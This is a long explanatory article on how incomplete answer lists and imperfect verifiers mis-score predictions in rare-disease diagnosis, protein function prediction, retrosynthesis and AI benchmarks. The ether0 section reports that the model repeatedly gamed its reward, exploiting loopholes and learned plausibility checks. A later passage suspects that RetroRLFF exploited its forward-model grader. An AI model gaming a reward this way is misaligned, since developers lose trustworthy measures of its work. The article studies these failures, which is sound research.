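False alarms are especially common when a program looks for rare diseases among ordinary patients. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a screening model on 31,505 patients. The model flagged 77.8% of those with a rare disease and 6.5% of the others. About 82% of its alarms were correct, but rare diseases made up around 27% of the cases in the data, compared with an estimated 3.5% to 5.9% of the population.

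Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease. The model would flag 39 of them and miss 11. It would also flag 62 of the 950 patients without one, so only 39% of its alarms would be correct. A reward with little penalty for false alarms would lower that share.

The study by Jiang and colleagues also gives a reason to be suspicious of diagnoses without support in the reference. The combined system was right 52.7% of the time when it moved a disease that Phenomizer ranked between second and tenth into first place, but only 10.3% of the time when it chose a disease from outside Phenomizer's top 100. Still, automatically rejecting every choice from outside the top 100 would have eliminated 9.2% of the system's correct diagnoses.

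An apparently new disease can also be two known diseases in the same person. In 19 of their 1,000 patients, Malmgren and colleagues found variants in two genes that might explain the patient's symptoms. Orphanet's requirement of a second patient guards against mistaking such a combination for a new disease.

Clinical genetics can be strict without treating the unknown as false, because laboratories can classify a variant as harmful, harmless or of "uncertain significance". Yoon and colleagues did not count uncertain variants as diagnoses, but a laboratory can keep them on file and reanalyse them later. One of the bronchiectasis patients, a nine-year-old boy, had two uncertain variants in the cystic fibrosis gene and a borderline sweat test. After reanalysis, both variants were reclassified as probably harmful, and he was diagnosed with the disease.

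A verifier for AI diagnoses could follow the same practice for patients who have no confirmed disease. It would give no credit for an unlisted diagnosis, store the answer as unresolved, and check it again when the list changes. Orphanet publishes a new release every July with a file of the changes, which could make much of the checking automatic.

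## Protein functions: predictions scored before the experiments are done

Biologists can read a protein's sequence far faster than they can determine its function. UniProt, the main protein database, holds more than 250 million sequences, according to *Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors* (2024). The paper on TransFew, a prediction program, reports that fewer than 1% of proteins have experimentally determined functions. Researchers therefore use programs to predict the rest, and test the programs by comparing their predictions with functions found in experiments.

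The reference for this comparison is the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary of more than 50,000 terms. Each term describes a protein's chemical activity, a process it takes part in, or the part of the cell where it works. An annotation links a protein to a term. A protein can have many functions, and biologists may have tested for only one or two of them. *Phylogenetic Profiling* (2015) therefore warns that counting every unlisted prediction as a false positive biases the results.

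### How CAFA scores predictions

Since 2010, researchers have run a recurring contest called the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA). *New Drosophila Long-Term Memory Genes Revealed by Assessing Computational Function Prediction Methods* describes the procedure in the contest's early rounds. The organizers release a large set of proteins whose functions are unknown or partly known, and teams have four months to submit predictions. The organizers then wait 6 to 12 months while biologists publish new experiments and curators enter the findings in databases. Only proteins that gain experimental annotations in this period enter the test set, and the organizers score the predictions against those annotations.

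Only experimental annotations count in the scoring, because programs produced most of the others. In March 2018, 187 of the databases' 302,121 annotations for one kind of cell motility came from experiments. Scoring predictions against all of them would mostly have measured whether one program agreed with another.

The delay makes it hard for teams to look up the answers, but some answers may already be public elsewhere. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*, describe a case from the third round, CAFA3. Many annotations for the yeast *Candida albicans* seemed new, but a specialist database had held them for years before the main database imported them. The organizers removed these annotations from the test set.

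The reference is still incomplete after the delay, so the organizers count a predicted function as wrong if nobody has recorded it by the day of scoring.

### How precision can rise without a better program

Suppose a program predicts ten functions for a protein. The database lists four of them when the predictions are first scored, so the measured precision is 40%. Two years later, experiments have confirmed three more, and the same predictions have a measured precision of 70%.

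The new experiments also find functions that the program did not predict. The table compares two possible numbers of new functions, assuming that the database listed eight at first. Recall is the share of the listed functions that the program predicted.

| | First scoring | Two years later, 6 new functions | Two years later, 12 new functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions predicted | 10 | 10 | 10 |
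| Functions listed | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Predictions confirmed | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Precision | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Recall | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

CAFA's best-known score, Fmax, is the highest F1 that a program reaches at any confidence threshold. In the last column, precision rises by 30 points but recall falls, so F1 hardly changes.

Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, derived how F1 changes as annotations accumulate. The same reasoning gives a simple formula for precision. If ρ is the number of new annotations divided by the number of old ones, then

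new precision = old precision × (1 + ρ × recall on new annotations / recall on old annotations)

In the middle column, ρ is 6/8 and the program finds half of the old functions and half of the new ones, so precision is multiplied by 1.75. In the last column, ρ is 12/8, but the program finds only a quarter of the new functions, so the factor is again 1.75.

Jiang, Clark and colleagues consider lower recall on new annotations more realistic, because programs learn from a limited and possibly biased set of old ones. When they halved this recall in a simulation, missing annotations had a much smaller effect on F1. The effect on semantic distance, a score that gives more weight to specific functions, shrank less. An evaluation's robustness to missing annotations can therefore depend on the measure used.

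### Whether the rankings survive

*Benchmarking gene ontology function predictions using negative annotations* (2020) argues that CAFA systematically underestimates precision because it has not fully accounted for the open-world assumption, under which a predicted function may be correct even if it is unlisted.

Mousefunc, an earlier contest for predicting the functions of mouse genes, suggests how large the error can be. *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment of gene function* (2013) reports that the assessors checked 36 high-scoring predictions that had been counted as wrong against the reference, and found support in the literature for about 60%. The programs' combined precision was 41% at a recall of 20%. If 60% of all the apparent errors at that level had been correct, the true precision would have been about 76%. That estimate is probably too high, because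 the assessors had chosen high-scoring predictions to check.

Jiang, Clark and colleagues defended the contests. They simulated the process with real annotations, scoring predictions and then rescoring them when more annotations became available. They found that missing annotations could change the scores significantly, but that under realistic assumptions large-scale evaluations were meaningful and "almost surprisingly reliable".

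Both sides can be right, because a ranking can be correct even when every score is too low. A program's measured precision is its true precision multiplied by the share of its correct predictions that the database already lists. If that share is the same for all programs, the ranking is still correct.

The ranking of the programs can change if they predict different kinds of functions. Suppose a second program also predicts ten functions and gets eight right, but specialises in processes that few laboratories study, so the database lists only two of the eight. It scores 20% at the first scoring, while the program in the example above scores 40% with only seven correct predictions.

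*On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports on CAFA4, which compared 148 methods on 46,205 proteins after a five-year wait, the longest in any round. The rankings stayed stable over the years in the traditional tests, which use proteins that had no experimental annotations in the relevant part of the Gene Ontology before the deadline. This is good evidence for the defenders, at least for functions that biologists test within five years, but it is weak evidence about functions that may go untested for decades.

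### Proteins with some functions already listed

CAFA4 introduced a test for "partial knowledge" proteins, which already had experimental annotations in one part of the Gene Ontology and gained more in the same part. The methods performed worse on these proteins, and the rankings were less stable.

*Advances in protein function prediction from the fifth CAFA challenge* (2026) reports that the methods in CAFA5 were more accurate than those in any earlier round, and attributes the improvement to protein language models, predicted 3D structures and the growth of experimental annotations. The organizers also tested the methods on a strict set of unpublished annotations, which no team could have found in the literature. But CAFA5 too showed that methods need to make better use of a protein's known functions to predict the missing ones.

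More recent scores show the same weakness. *LAFA* (2026) introduces a system that scores prediction methods repeatedly instead of once every three years. *PROTEA fullgo* reports the results for 7,401 proteins, based on annotations added between September 2025 and March 2026. The score is a version of F1 that gives more weight to informative terms. "Limited knowledge" proteins had annotations only in other parts of the Gene Ontology.

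| Proteins | PROTEA | PROTEA using only similarity search | FunBind | TransFew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 0.477 | 0.412 | 0.441 | 0.428 |
| Limited knowledge | 0.482 | 0.394 | 0.451 | 0.485 |
| Partial knowledge | 0.215 | 0.165 | 0.205 | 0.230 |
| All three groups | 0.391 | 0.324 | 0.366 | 0.381 |

All the methods score much lower on partly annotated proteins than on new ones, and only TransFew keeps more than half of its score. The remaining functions may be harder to predict, but missing answers could also lower the scores. If a program correctly predicts five unrecorded functions of a protein and biologists confirm only one within six months, the program's measured precision is 20%. PROTEA leads overall, but TransFew does slightly better on partly annotated proteins, so the test set also affects which method comes first.

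The sixth round will add further evidence. Friedberg (2025) announced it in October 2025, in *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*, with $50,000 in prizes. The contest calendar clist.by lists its closing date as 2 February 2026.

### Testing the predictions in the laboratory

Researchers can test the predictions themselves instead of waiting for others to publish. *The impact of incomplete knowledge on evaluation* (2009) built an experimental benchmark from yeast genes involved in mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Zhou and colleagues later did this on a larger scale for CAFA3 and a follow-up contest, CAFA-π.

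The researchers studied *Candida albicans* and the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, using collections of mutants that each lacked one working gene. Both can form biofilms, layers of cells that stick together on a surface. A normal *Candida* colony looks wrinkled on the test medium, so a smooth colony suggests that the missing gene helps form biofilms. For *Pseudomonas*, they also placed mutants on soft agar to see which could not swim properly.

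The next table compares the results with the database annotations. Coverage is the share of genes identified by the screen that already had the annotation.

| Screen | Genes identified | Already annotated | Coverage | Share of unannotated genes identified | Annotated genes not confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Candida*, biofilm | 245 | 5 | 2.0% | 10.6% | 29 of 34 |
| *Pseudomonas*, biofilm | 541 | 9 | 1.7% | 13.2% | 25 of 34 |
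| *Pseudomonas*, motility | 424 | 21 | 5.0% | 11.2% | 12 of 33 |

If the screens are right, a verifier that relied on the database would have rejected at least 95% of the correct genes. But about 87% to 89% of the unannotated genes did not have the function, so rejecting one picked at random would usually have been correct.

The screens have their own errors. Some mutants probably swam badly because they could not make biotin, a vitamin missing from the medium, rather than because the gene they lacked has a direct role in swimming. Counting such genes makes the database look less complete than it is. The last column shows errors in the other direction. For example, the *Candida* protein Wor1 is important for biofilms in strains that produce a mating pheromone, but the screen used a strain that does not need Wor1. A verifier based only on the screen would have rejected a correct prediction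 about this protein.

The programs did not score better against more complete answers. For biofilms, none of them exceeded an AUROC of 0.60 in either organism. AUROC is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen gene with the function above one without it, so guessing gives 0.50. For *Pseudomonas*, all the programs did worse than a simple comparison of which genes are active at the same time. Missing annotations can hardly explain such low scores, since the researchers had tested most of the genes directly. The programs were poor at this task, perhaps partly because annotations were missing from their training data.

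Programs did better in a smaller test on fruit flies. The researchers used predictions from earlier CAFA rounds to choose 29 genes that might affect long-term memory but weren't annotated as doing so. Female flies lay fewer eggs after seeing parasitic wasps, and normally continue to do so after the wasps are gone. The researchers suppressed each gene in a part of the brain associated with memory and counted the eggs on the second day after exposure. They identified 11 or 12 long-term memory genes (the paper gives both numbers), about 40% of those tested, and a closed-world verifier would have rejected the predictions for all of them.

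### Why databases rarely record negative results

The most direct way to follow the open-world assumption is to count a prediction as wrong only if the database records that the protein lacks the function. But Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction*, note that databases such as the Gene Ontology rarely contain these negative annotations. Biologists have less reason to publish a test that found nothing, and a negative result is harder to generalise. One successful experiment can establish that a protein has a function, while a failed one may only mean that the protein isn't needed for that function in the strain or medium tested, as with Wor1.

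*Benchmarking gene ontology function predictions using negative annotations* takes its negatives from the family trees of related proteins. Experts mark where in a tree a function appeared or disappeared, and infer from this that some of the proteins lack it. The benchmark has equal numbers of positive and negative annotations, and its negatives are much more informative than the few previously available from experiments.

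A balanced test, with equal numbers of true and false annotations, is a fairer test of whether a program can tell them apart, but its precision figures do not apply to ordinary use. Suppose a program accepts 60% of the true annotations and 10% of the false ones. Its precision is 86% on the balanced test, but it would be 42% in the *Candida* screen, where 10.6% of the genes had the function.

Developers also need negatives for training, because several of the most powerful learning methods require examples of proteins without the function. Most have chosen them by rules of thumb. Youngs and colleagues compared these rules by choosing negatives from older data and checking them against annotations added later. A protein later annotated with the function was clearly a bad choice, but one that still lacks the annotation may not have been tested for it yet.

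*Predicting protein functions using positive-unlabeled ranking with ontology-based priors* treats unlisted functions as unlabeled, so it doesn't need confirmed negatives. Training uses the recorded functions and an estimate of how common each function is, which allows for some unlabeled proteins having that function. If the estimate is too low, training will still treat too many true functions as false.

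### Well-studied proteins gain annotations first

CAFA's test set depends on which proteins biologists choose to study. Before the fly experiment, 217 fruit fly proteins had annotations for long-term memory, compared with seven human proteins. Humans surely have more than seven proteins involved in long-term memory, but the experiments are much easier to do in flies. In CAFA3, bacterial proteins were such a small part of the test set that they often had no visible effect on the overall results.

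Waiting longer does not necessarily help. Suppose 500 well-known proteins each have a 20% chance per year of gaining their first annotation, and 500 obscure ones each have a 1% chance. After one year, the test set contains about 100 well-known proteins and 5 obscure ones. After five years, it contains about 336 and 25, so the obscure proteins' share has risen only from 5% to 7%. A program that works well on well-known proteins can rank first throughout, even if it is useless for obscure ones.

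Programs can also exploit uneven data. *Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment of gene function* describes a reanalysis of the Mousefunc data and other gene networks, which found that assigning every function to the genes with the most connections was surprisingly effective. Biologists have probably recorded more connections for the genes they have studied most, and those genes also have more known functions. The strategy therefore does well on a test drawn from existing knowledge, but it gives no specific information about what a gene does.

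Predictions can influence which experiments biologists run, as they did in the fly study. If biologists mostly test what popular programs predict, those programs' correct predictions will enter the database sooner than equally good predictions from a program nobody uses.

Genome-wide screens avoid much of this bias because they test obscure genes along with well-studied ones. But the CAFA screens covered only biofilm formation and motility in two microbes, while the Gene Ontology has more than 50,000 terms.

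## Chemical synthesis: replacing the list of known routes with a test

A grader doesn't need a complete list of answers if it can test each answer directly. Chemists have tried this for retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from a target molecule to starting materials that react to make it. In the single-step version, a model proposes one set of reactants for the target. Planning software repeats the step on each reactant until it reaches chemicals a laboratory can buy.

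Researchers usually test these models on USPTO-50K, a set of 50,016 reactions from US patents that gives only one set of reactants for most products. Schwaller, Petraglia and colleagues (2019) found at least two recorded sets of reactants for 6% of products in a larger patent collection and 14% in a commercial database (*Predicting retrosynthetic pathways using a combined linguistic model and hyper-graph exploration strategy*). The share that chemists could make in several ways is certainly higher, because a patent need not list the routes its inventors didn't use.

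### One molecule, two routes

A chemist can make isoamyl acetate, for example, by heating isoamyl alcohol with acetic acid or by mixing the same alcohol with acetyl chloride. Both reactions attach the same acetyl group to the alcohol, but the first produces water as a by-product and the second produces hydrogen chloride.

Suppose the dataset records only the acetic acid route. An exact-match grader converts each molecule to a standard text notation, sorts the reactants and compares the result with the record. This removes most form mismatches, such as differences in the order or spelling of the reactants. But the acetyl chloride route still scores 0, the same as two chemicals that do not react.

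Some graders give partial credit. *DeepRetro* (2025) also reports how often a proposal shares a key reactant with the recorded route. The acetyl chloride route could pass this check because both routes use isoamyl alcohol, but so could a proposal to mix isoamyl alcohol with table salt, which makes nothing useful.

Partial credit doesn't help when two routes have no reactant in common. *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case from USPTO-50K. The recorded route joins an organotin compound to benzoyl chloride. The paper's model, RetroRLFF, proposed two other reactants and a well-known reaction that leaves no tin waste. A chemist would still have to check that the right part of the molecule reacts, but exact matching rejects the proposal without any such check.

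### Running the reaction forward

Schwaller and colleagues proposed a different score, round-trip accuracy. After the retrosynthesis model proposes reactants, a second model, called the forward model, predicts what they would produce. The proposal passes if the predicted product is the target molecule. That molecule is given in the question, so the grader needs no list of routes. Predicting the product is also easier than proposing reactants, because a set of reactants usually has one main product, while many sets of reactants can make the same product.

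In the 2019 study, four combinations of model and test data had round-trip accuracies between 71% and 81%. Lan and colleagues later reported both scores for 15 systems. The table shows six of them, scored on their first proposal for each molecule.

| System | Exact match | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| RetroSim | 37.3% | 61.1% |
| LocalRetro | 53.1% | 65.6% |
| RetroPrime | 51.4% | 80.4% |
| R-SMILES | 55.7% | 81.6% |
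| EditRetro | 60.8% | 81.5% |
| RetroRLFF | 57.9% | 90.1% |

Of the 15 systems, EditRetro has the best exact-match score and RetroRLFF has the best round-trip score. Subtracting a system's exact-match score from its round-trip score gives a minimum share of proposals that pass the round trip without matching the record. This minimum is 21% for EditRetro and 32% for RetroRLFF.

Round-trip scores from different papers are hard to compare. *RetroDiff* (2023) reports 82.1% for LocalRetro, 16 points higher than in the table. Part of the gap may come from its more generous rule, which also accepts any proposal that matches the record, whatever the forward model predicts. *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* (2026) uses a different forward model. When a system makes several proposals, some researchers count the molecule as solved if any proposal passes, while others report the share that pass. *Re-evaluating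 Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus* (2023) criticizes using one name for both measures.

Useless answers can also get a high round-trip score. On one of Schwaller and colleagues' test sets, three models scored 79.1%, 74.9% and 71.1%, but chemists preferred them in the reverse order. The top-scoring model's routes often added a protecting group and then removed it for no good reason. The forward model predicts such reactions confidently, so each step passes even though the route makes little progress. Schwaller and colleagues therefore added other measures, including the variety of reaction types proposed.

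### What chemists think of the unrecorded routes

Lan and colleagues asked organic chemists to rank three sets of reactants for each of 131 test molecules by how feasible the synthesis looked. The sets, shown unlabeled and in random order, were the recorded reactants, RetroRLFF's proposal and EditRetro's proposal. The chemists preferred RetroRLFF's proposal to the record for 94 molecules (71.8%), preferred the record for 36 and called one a tie.

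The number of ties is surprisingly low. Lan and colleagues describe the molecules as a random sample of the test set, where RetroRLFF's first proposal matches the record 57.9% of the time, so about 76 of the 131 comparisons should have been between identical sets of reactants. Either the sample contained mostly molecules whose proposals differed from the record, or the chemists ranked identical sets differently. In the first case, the result is good evidence that many routes rejected by exact matching are sound, but the 71.8% figure doesn't apply to the whole test set. In the second, the rankings are unreliable.

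The chemists also judged the routes on paper. The recorded reactions come from patents, but nobody tested the proposed alternatives for this comparison. Lan and colleagues caution that expert preference does not establish that a reaction will work.

### How often the forward model is wrong

In Schwaller and colleagues' study, experts checked 50 of the forward model's predictions and judged 78% correct. A forward model learns from recorded reactions, so it may predict the wrong product for an unfamiliar reaction that would work. Its training data usually includes no examples of reactants that fail to react, so it may also predict a product for a mixture that would not react.

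*FREA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors. Two chemists labeled 751 reactions without knowing where each came from. They called a reaction feasible if it listed every essential reactant and if reasonable conditions would produce the target in a form a chemist could isolate.

The verifier, a forward model called BARTSmiles, accepted a reaction if the target was among the ten products it predicted as most likely. The table gives J, which here is the share of feasible reactions accepted minus the share of infeasible reactions accepted, calculated from the published balanced accuracy.

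| Source of the reactions | Judged feasible | J |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from eight retrosynthesis models | 197 of 282 | 0.46 |
| Experiments with a recorded yield of zero | 79 of 93 | 0.49 |
| Recorded reactions edited by language models | 32 of 87 | 0.18 |
| Reactions generated by five automatic methods | 33 of 289 | 0.14 |

The forward model's verdicts on actual proposals were informative but far from reliable. They were much worse on edited and generated reactions, which depart from the recorded patterns. Yu and colleagues tested two forward models, each with two scoring rules, and these verifiers accepted only 28% to 38% of the feasible edited reactions and 12% to 33% of the feasible generated ones. Much like a list, a forward model can therefore reject correct answers because they are unlike the recorded reactions.

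These rates were calculated from only 65 feasible reactions, all of which came from attempts to create infeasible ones. The chemists also accepted reactions in which the target is a minor product, while forward models mainly learn to predict major products. However, round-trip scoring usually checks only the most likely product, so it would reject even more of these reactions than the ten-product rule.

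The four verifiers also wrongly accepted infeasible reactions. Their published accuracies imply that each accepted between seven and nine of the 14 zero-yield reactions that the chemists judged infeasible. In a harder test, a program split the target molecule at a different place from the recorded reaction and completed the pieces into reactants. The two forward models usually ranked the infeasible results above feasible generated reactions, with AUROCs of 0.26 and 0.33, where guessing gives 0.50. They did much better on actual proposals, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79.

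Training on failed reactions might help, but chemists seldom publish them. Even a recorded yield of zero is weak evidence that a reaction is impossible, since the chemists thought 85% of those reactions could work under suitable conditions. Yu and colleagues therefore generated millions of reactions to use as negative examples. Assuming that such reactions are infeasible is risky, because 11% of the 289 they sampled were feasible.

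Adding these negatives to a forward model's training raised its AUROC on the alternative break points from 0.33 to 0.94. It did not improve the screening of actual proposals, where the AUROC was 0.77 with the negatives and 0.78 after the same amount of training without them. Negatives from one method clearly lowered the average AUROC. In the sample, 23% of that method's negatives were feasible reactions, and this mislabeling may be part of the reason, but the method also differed from the others in other ways.

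### How ether0's reward judges a synthesis

In June 2025 the research organization FutureHouse released ether0, a language model with 24 billion parameters that answers chemistry questions with molecules or reactions. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe training it with GRPO on 640,730 problems, including 67,252 on single-step synthesis.

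A proposed synthesis earns the accuracy reward only if every reactant is in a catalogue of purchasable compounds and a forward model, the Molecular Transformer, predicts the target as the product. The reward does not use a recorded route. The developers made the targets by applying standard reactions to building blocks from one supplier, so each target should have at least one route. They checked reactants against a much larger catalogue, ZINC20, so that other routes could pass too.

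The catalogue is stored in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses an item it contains but occasionally reports one it doesn't. The documentation for a public version, Ecosyste.ms' *molbloom*, gives a measured error rate of 0.0003 for reports that a compound is for sale. The reward thus applies the closed-world assumption to which compounds can be bought. That is reasonable because suppliers decide what is on the list. But the catalogue can go out of date, and a working reaction fails the test if one of its reactants is missing from the catalogue.

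Accepting many routes also makes it easier to start learning. In an early experiment, a model given no worked examples of retrosynthesis got no answers right at first, then learned the task by trial and error. The release announcement, *ether0* by Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025), reports that accuracy on one task without starting examples stayed at 0% for about 100 training steps, until the model happened to get some answers right.

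The main retrosynthesis run scored 384 answers per step. Suppose a target has five workable routes and the policy finds each with probability 0.1%. If the verifier accepts all five, a step has an 85% chance of producing at least one accepted answer. If it accepts only the one that is recorded, the chance is 32%.

ether0 scored higher than the general-purpose and chemistry models it was compared with on every type of open-answer task. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that having many correct answers helped, because the model could explore instead of memorizing one answer. The evaluation used the same kinds of checks as the reward, though, so it could not detect syntheses that only look right to the forward model.

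That forward model, the Molecular Transformer, scored only 64.1% on ether0's separate test of predicting reaction products, which is its main task. The model trained with it as a checker, ether0, scored 70%. The Molecular Transformer probably did better on the synthesis problems, whose targets came from standard reactions.

### Loopholes and lists of known parts

Other ether0 tasks tested a property of the answer. For example, the model could answer a question about a molecular formula with any plausible molecule that contained the right atoms. Such a test can accept molecules that nobody has made, but it needs a definition of "plausible".

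ether0 repeatedly found answers that satisfied the reward but no chemist would want. *Automating Science*, Latent Space's interview with ether0 developer Andrew White, describes a series of these loopholes, which led the team to build its catalogue of purchasable compounds. Narayanan and colleagues also tried hand-written rules and trained models as plausibility checks, and ether0 learned to exploit those too.

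The check the developers kept breaks a proposed molecule into its rings and small groups of neighboring atoms, and accepts it only if every piece occurs in a collection of known molecules. A new combination of familiar parts passes, but a stable molecule with an unfamiliar ring fails. This is still a closed-world rule, but it applies to parts instead of whole answers, so it allows far more new molecules than an answer key would. The developers call the check conservative, and it rejected many answers during training. They had good reason to accept this strictness, because a policy readily exploits false positives.

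For some properties, such as smell, no program could accurately assess a new molecule, so the developers returned to multiple-choice questions with answers from experiments.

### Rewarding both the record and the round trip

Lan and colleagues combined the two ways of grading in RetroRLFF's reward. A valid proposal receives

reward = αc + βf − cf − 1

where c is 1 if the proposal matches the record, f is 1 if it passes the round trip, and both are otherwise 0. An invalid proposal receives −1. The table shows the three settings they tried and the accuracy of the first proposal after training.

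| α, β | Reward for both | Match only | Round trip only | Exact match | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | – | 57.5% | 83.1% |
| 1.8, 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 57.9% | 90.1% |
| 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 48.7% | 93.8% |
| 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 52.4% | 88.3% |

With the first setting, the model passed the round trip more often without losing its ability to find recorded routes. The second setting gives the full reward to a recorded route and at most 0 to an unrecorded one, yet with it the model matched the record least often and passed the round trip most often. Lan and colleagues do not explain why, so the table is a poor guide to weighting the parts of the reward.

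The rise from 83.1% to 90.1% may also overstate the improvement, because the same forward model computed both the reward and the final score. Some of the rise could come from proposals that exploit that model's mistakes. The chemists, who judged the proposals independently of the forward model, preferred RetroRLFF to EditRetro for 67.9% of the molecules. But they did not compare RetroRLFF with the version from before reinforcement learning, so their rankings don't show how much of the rise was real.

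Using a different judge for the final score would help. Yu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra their definition of feasibility and asked them to judge the same 751 reactions. Claude had the best average balanced accuracy of any verifier they tested, at 68.0%. But on proposals from retrosynthesis models, Claude and GPT-6 Astra rejected only 45% to 58% of the infeasible reactions. At 4 to 6 cents per reaction, judging all of the roughly 485,000 answers in ether0's retrosynthesis run would cost about $19,000 to $29,000.

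## Benchmark answer keys that strong models outgrow

A benchmark's answer key usually stays the same for years while models improve. As a model gets better, correct answers make up a growing share of its answers marked wrong, so errors in the key that hardly affect a weak model's score can account for most of a strong model's apparent mistakes. These errors also limit the score a model can earn with correct answers. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, and a model that scores higher must have given some of the wrong answers in the key.

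An answer key may list a wrong answer, and correcting the entry fixes that. A key may also list a right answer but omit others that are equally right, in which case someone has to add them. A test, such as one that runs a program, may require a detail that is not in the question. Someone then has to rewrite the test or add the requirement to the question.

### Re-grading factual questions

Researchers noticed these problems early in open-domain question answering, where a system answers factual questions without being told which document to consult. The usual grader ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles, but otherwise requires an exact match with a listed answer. A system asked for a former name of Beijing gets no credit for "Jicheng" if the key lists only "Peking".

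Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, re-graded the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from the popular NQ-open collection. Two of the researchers judged 1,490 different answers with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system had given an answer or whether the key contained it. They disagreed on 13.6% of the answers, mostly because a question was ambiguous, had many possible answers or depended on the date. A third person settled the disagreements. The table shows five of the systems. The last three search Wikipedia, while InstructGPT answers without searching.

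| System | Exact match | Accuracy judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

EMDR² ranked first under exact match, but under human judgment InstructGPT with examples beat it by only about eight questions. The rest of the ranking changed too. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and values around 0 mean unrelated ones.

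Much of the difference came from writing style. The 64 examples raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21 points but its accuracy by only 4, probably because they showed the model how short its answers should be.

Exact match had rejected 493 correct answers. About half differed from a listed answer only in form, and 15.0% were more or less specific than the key, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Another 20.6% answered questions with many possible answers, such as a request for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, for which the key omits the Postal Service. In about 14% of cases, the question was ambiguous or the key was wrong.

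When Kamalloo and colleagues had InstructGPT compare the answers with the key, the number of correct answers marked wrong fell from 493 to 149. InstructGPT did worse on questions with many possible answers, and it accepted 30 of its own answers that people had rejected.

How much string matching distorts a ranking depends on the dataset. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared string matching with human judgment for five systems. On Natural Questions, human scores were 5 to 20 points higher than string-matching scores, and all five systems changed rank. On TriviaQA, no score rose by more than 5 points, and the ranking stayed the same.

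### Physics answers that corrected the key

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol that four physics benchmarks had marked wrong. The table shows what the reviewers found to be at fault.

| Benchmark | Answers marked wrong | Faulty question or key | Grader rejected a correct answer | Model was wrong |
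|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All four | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The model was at fault in fewer than 5% of the cases. Most of the grader errors occurred because the answer and the key were written in different forms, but some of the keys were plainly wrong. Because of an arithmetic slip, one key gave −√2 as the ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative. The model gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

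Ansari and colleagues then removed the faulty questions and graded new answers with a language model judge. GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on HLE-Physics and from 26.5% to 90.2% on PHYBench, where it moved from last of three models to first. Its lead on PHYBench was only 0.3 points, and the new ranking may favor it slightly because the reviewers examined only questions it had failed. If GPT-5.6-Sol's answer matched a faulty key, the question stayed in the benchmark and could still count against the other two models.

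Even leading specialists make mistakes in their answer keys. Physicists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations to *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, using web search and other tools, got 49 of them right.

The first grading had marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong. The researchers examined these cases and took them back to the contributing physicists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in every case.

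Chandra and colleagues do not give the exact number of such errors. If there were four, GPT-6 Astra would at first have had five answers marked wrong, four of them correct. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 27 of the 50 problems, would have solved about two of the same four, so only about two of its 25 rejected answers would have been correct. Errors in a key are therefore easier to find with a strong model, because it has so few answers marked wrong that people can check each one, and they have more reason to suspect the key.

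After the final runs, an automated analysis found two problems that did not specify which convention to use. The researchers extended the answer key to accept every convention the tested agents had used, but a future model could choose another valid one and be marked wrong. The only problem GPT-6 Astra failed was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. No other agent solved it, and the intended solution depends partly on wordplay on the question's terms.

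### Tests that demand unstated details

Tests for program code can reject correct answers, even though they can run any program and so should need no list of answers. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects. A model reads the description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. The projects' developers wrote most of these tests to check one particular repair, so a different repair that works can fail them.

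OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such problems from an earlier benchmark, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they reported.

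The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code. In one problem, a program must read type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A working fix that uses another name fails immediately. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't specify. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for two others. Another 5.1% had other faults.

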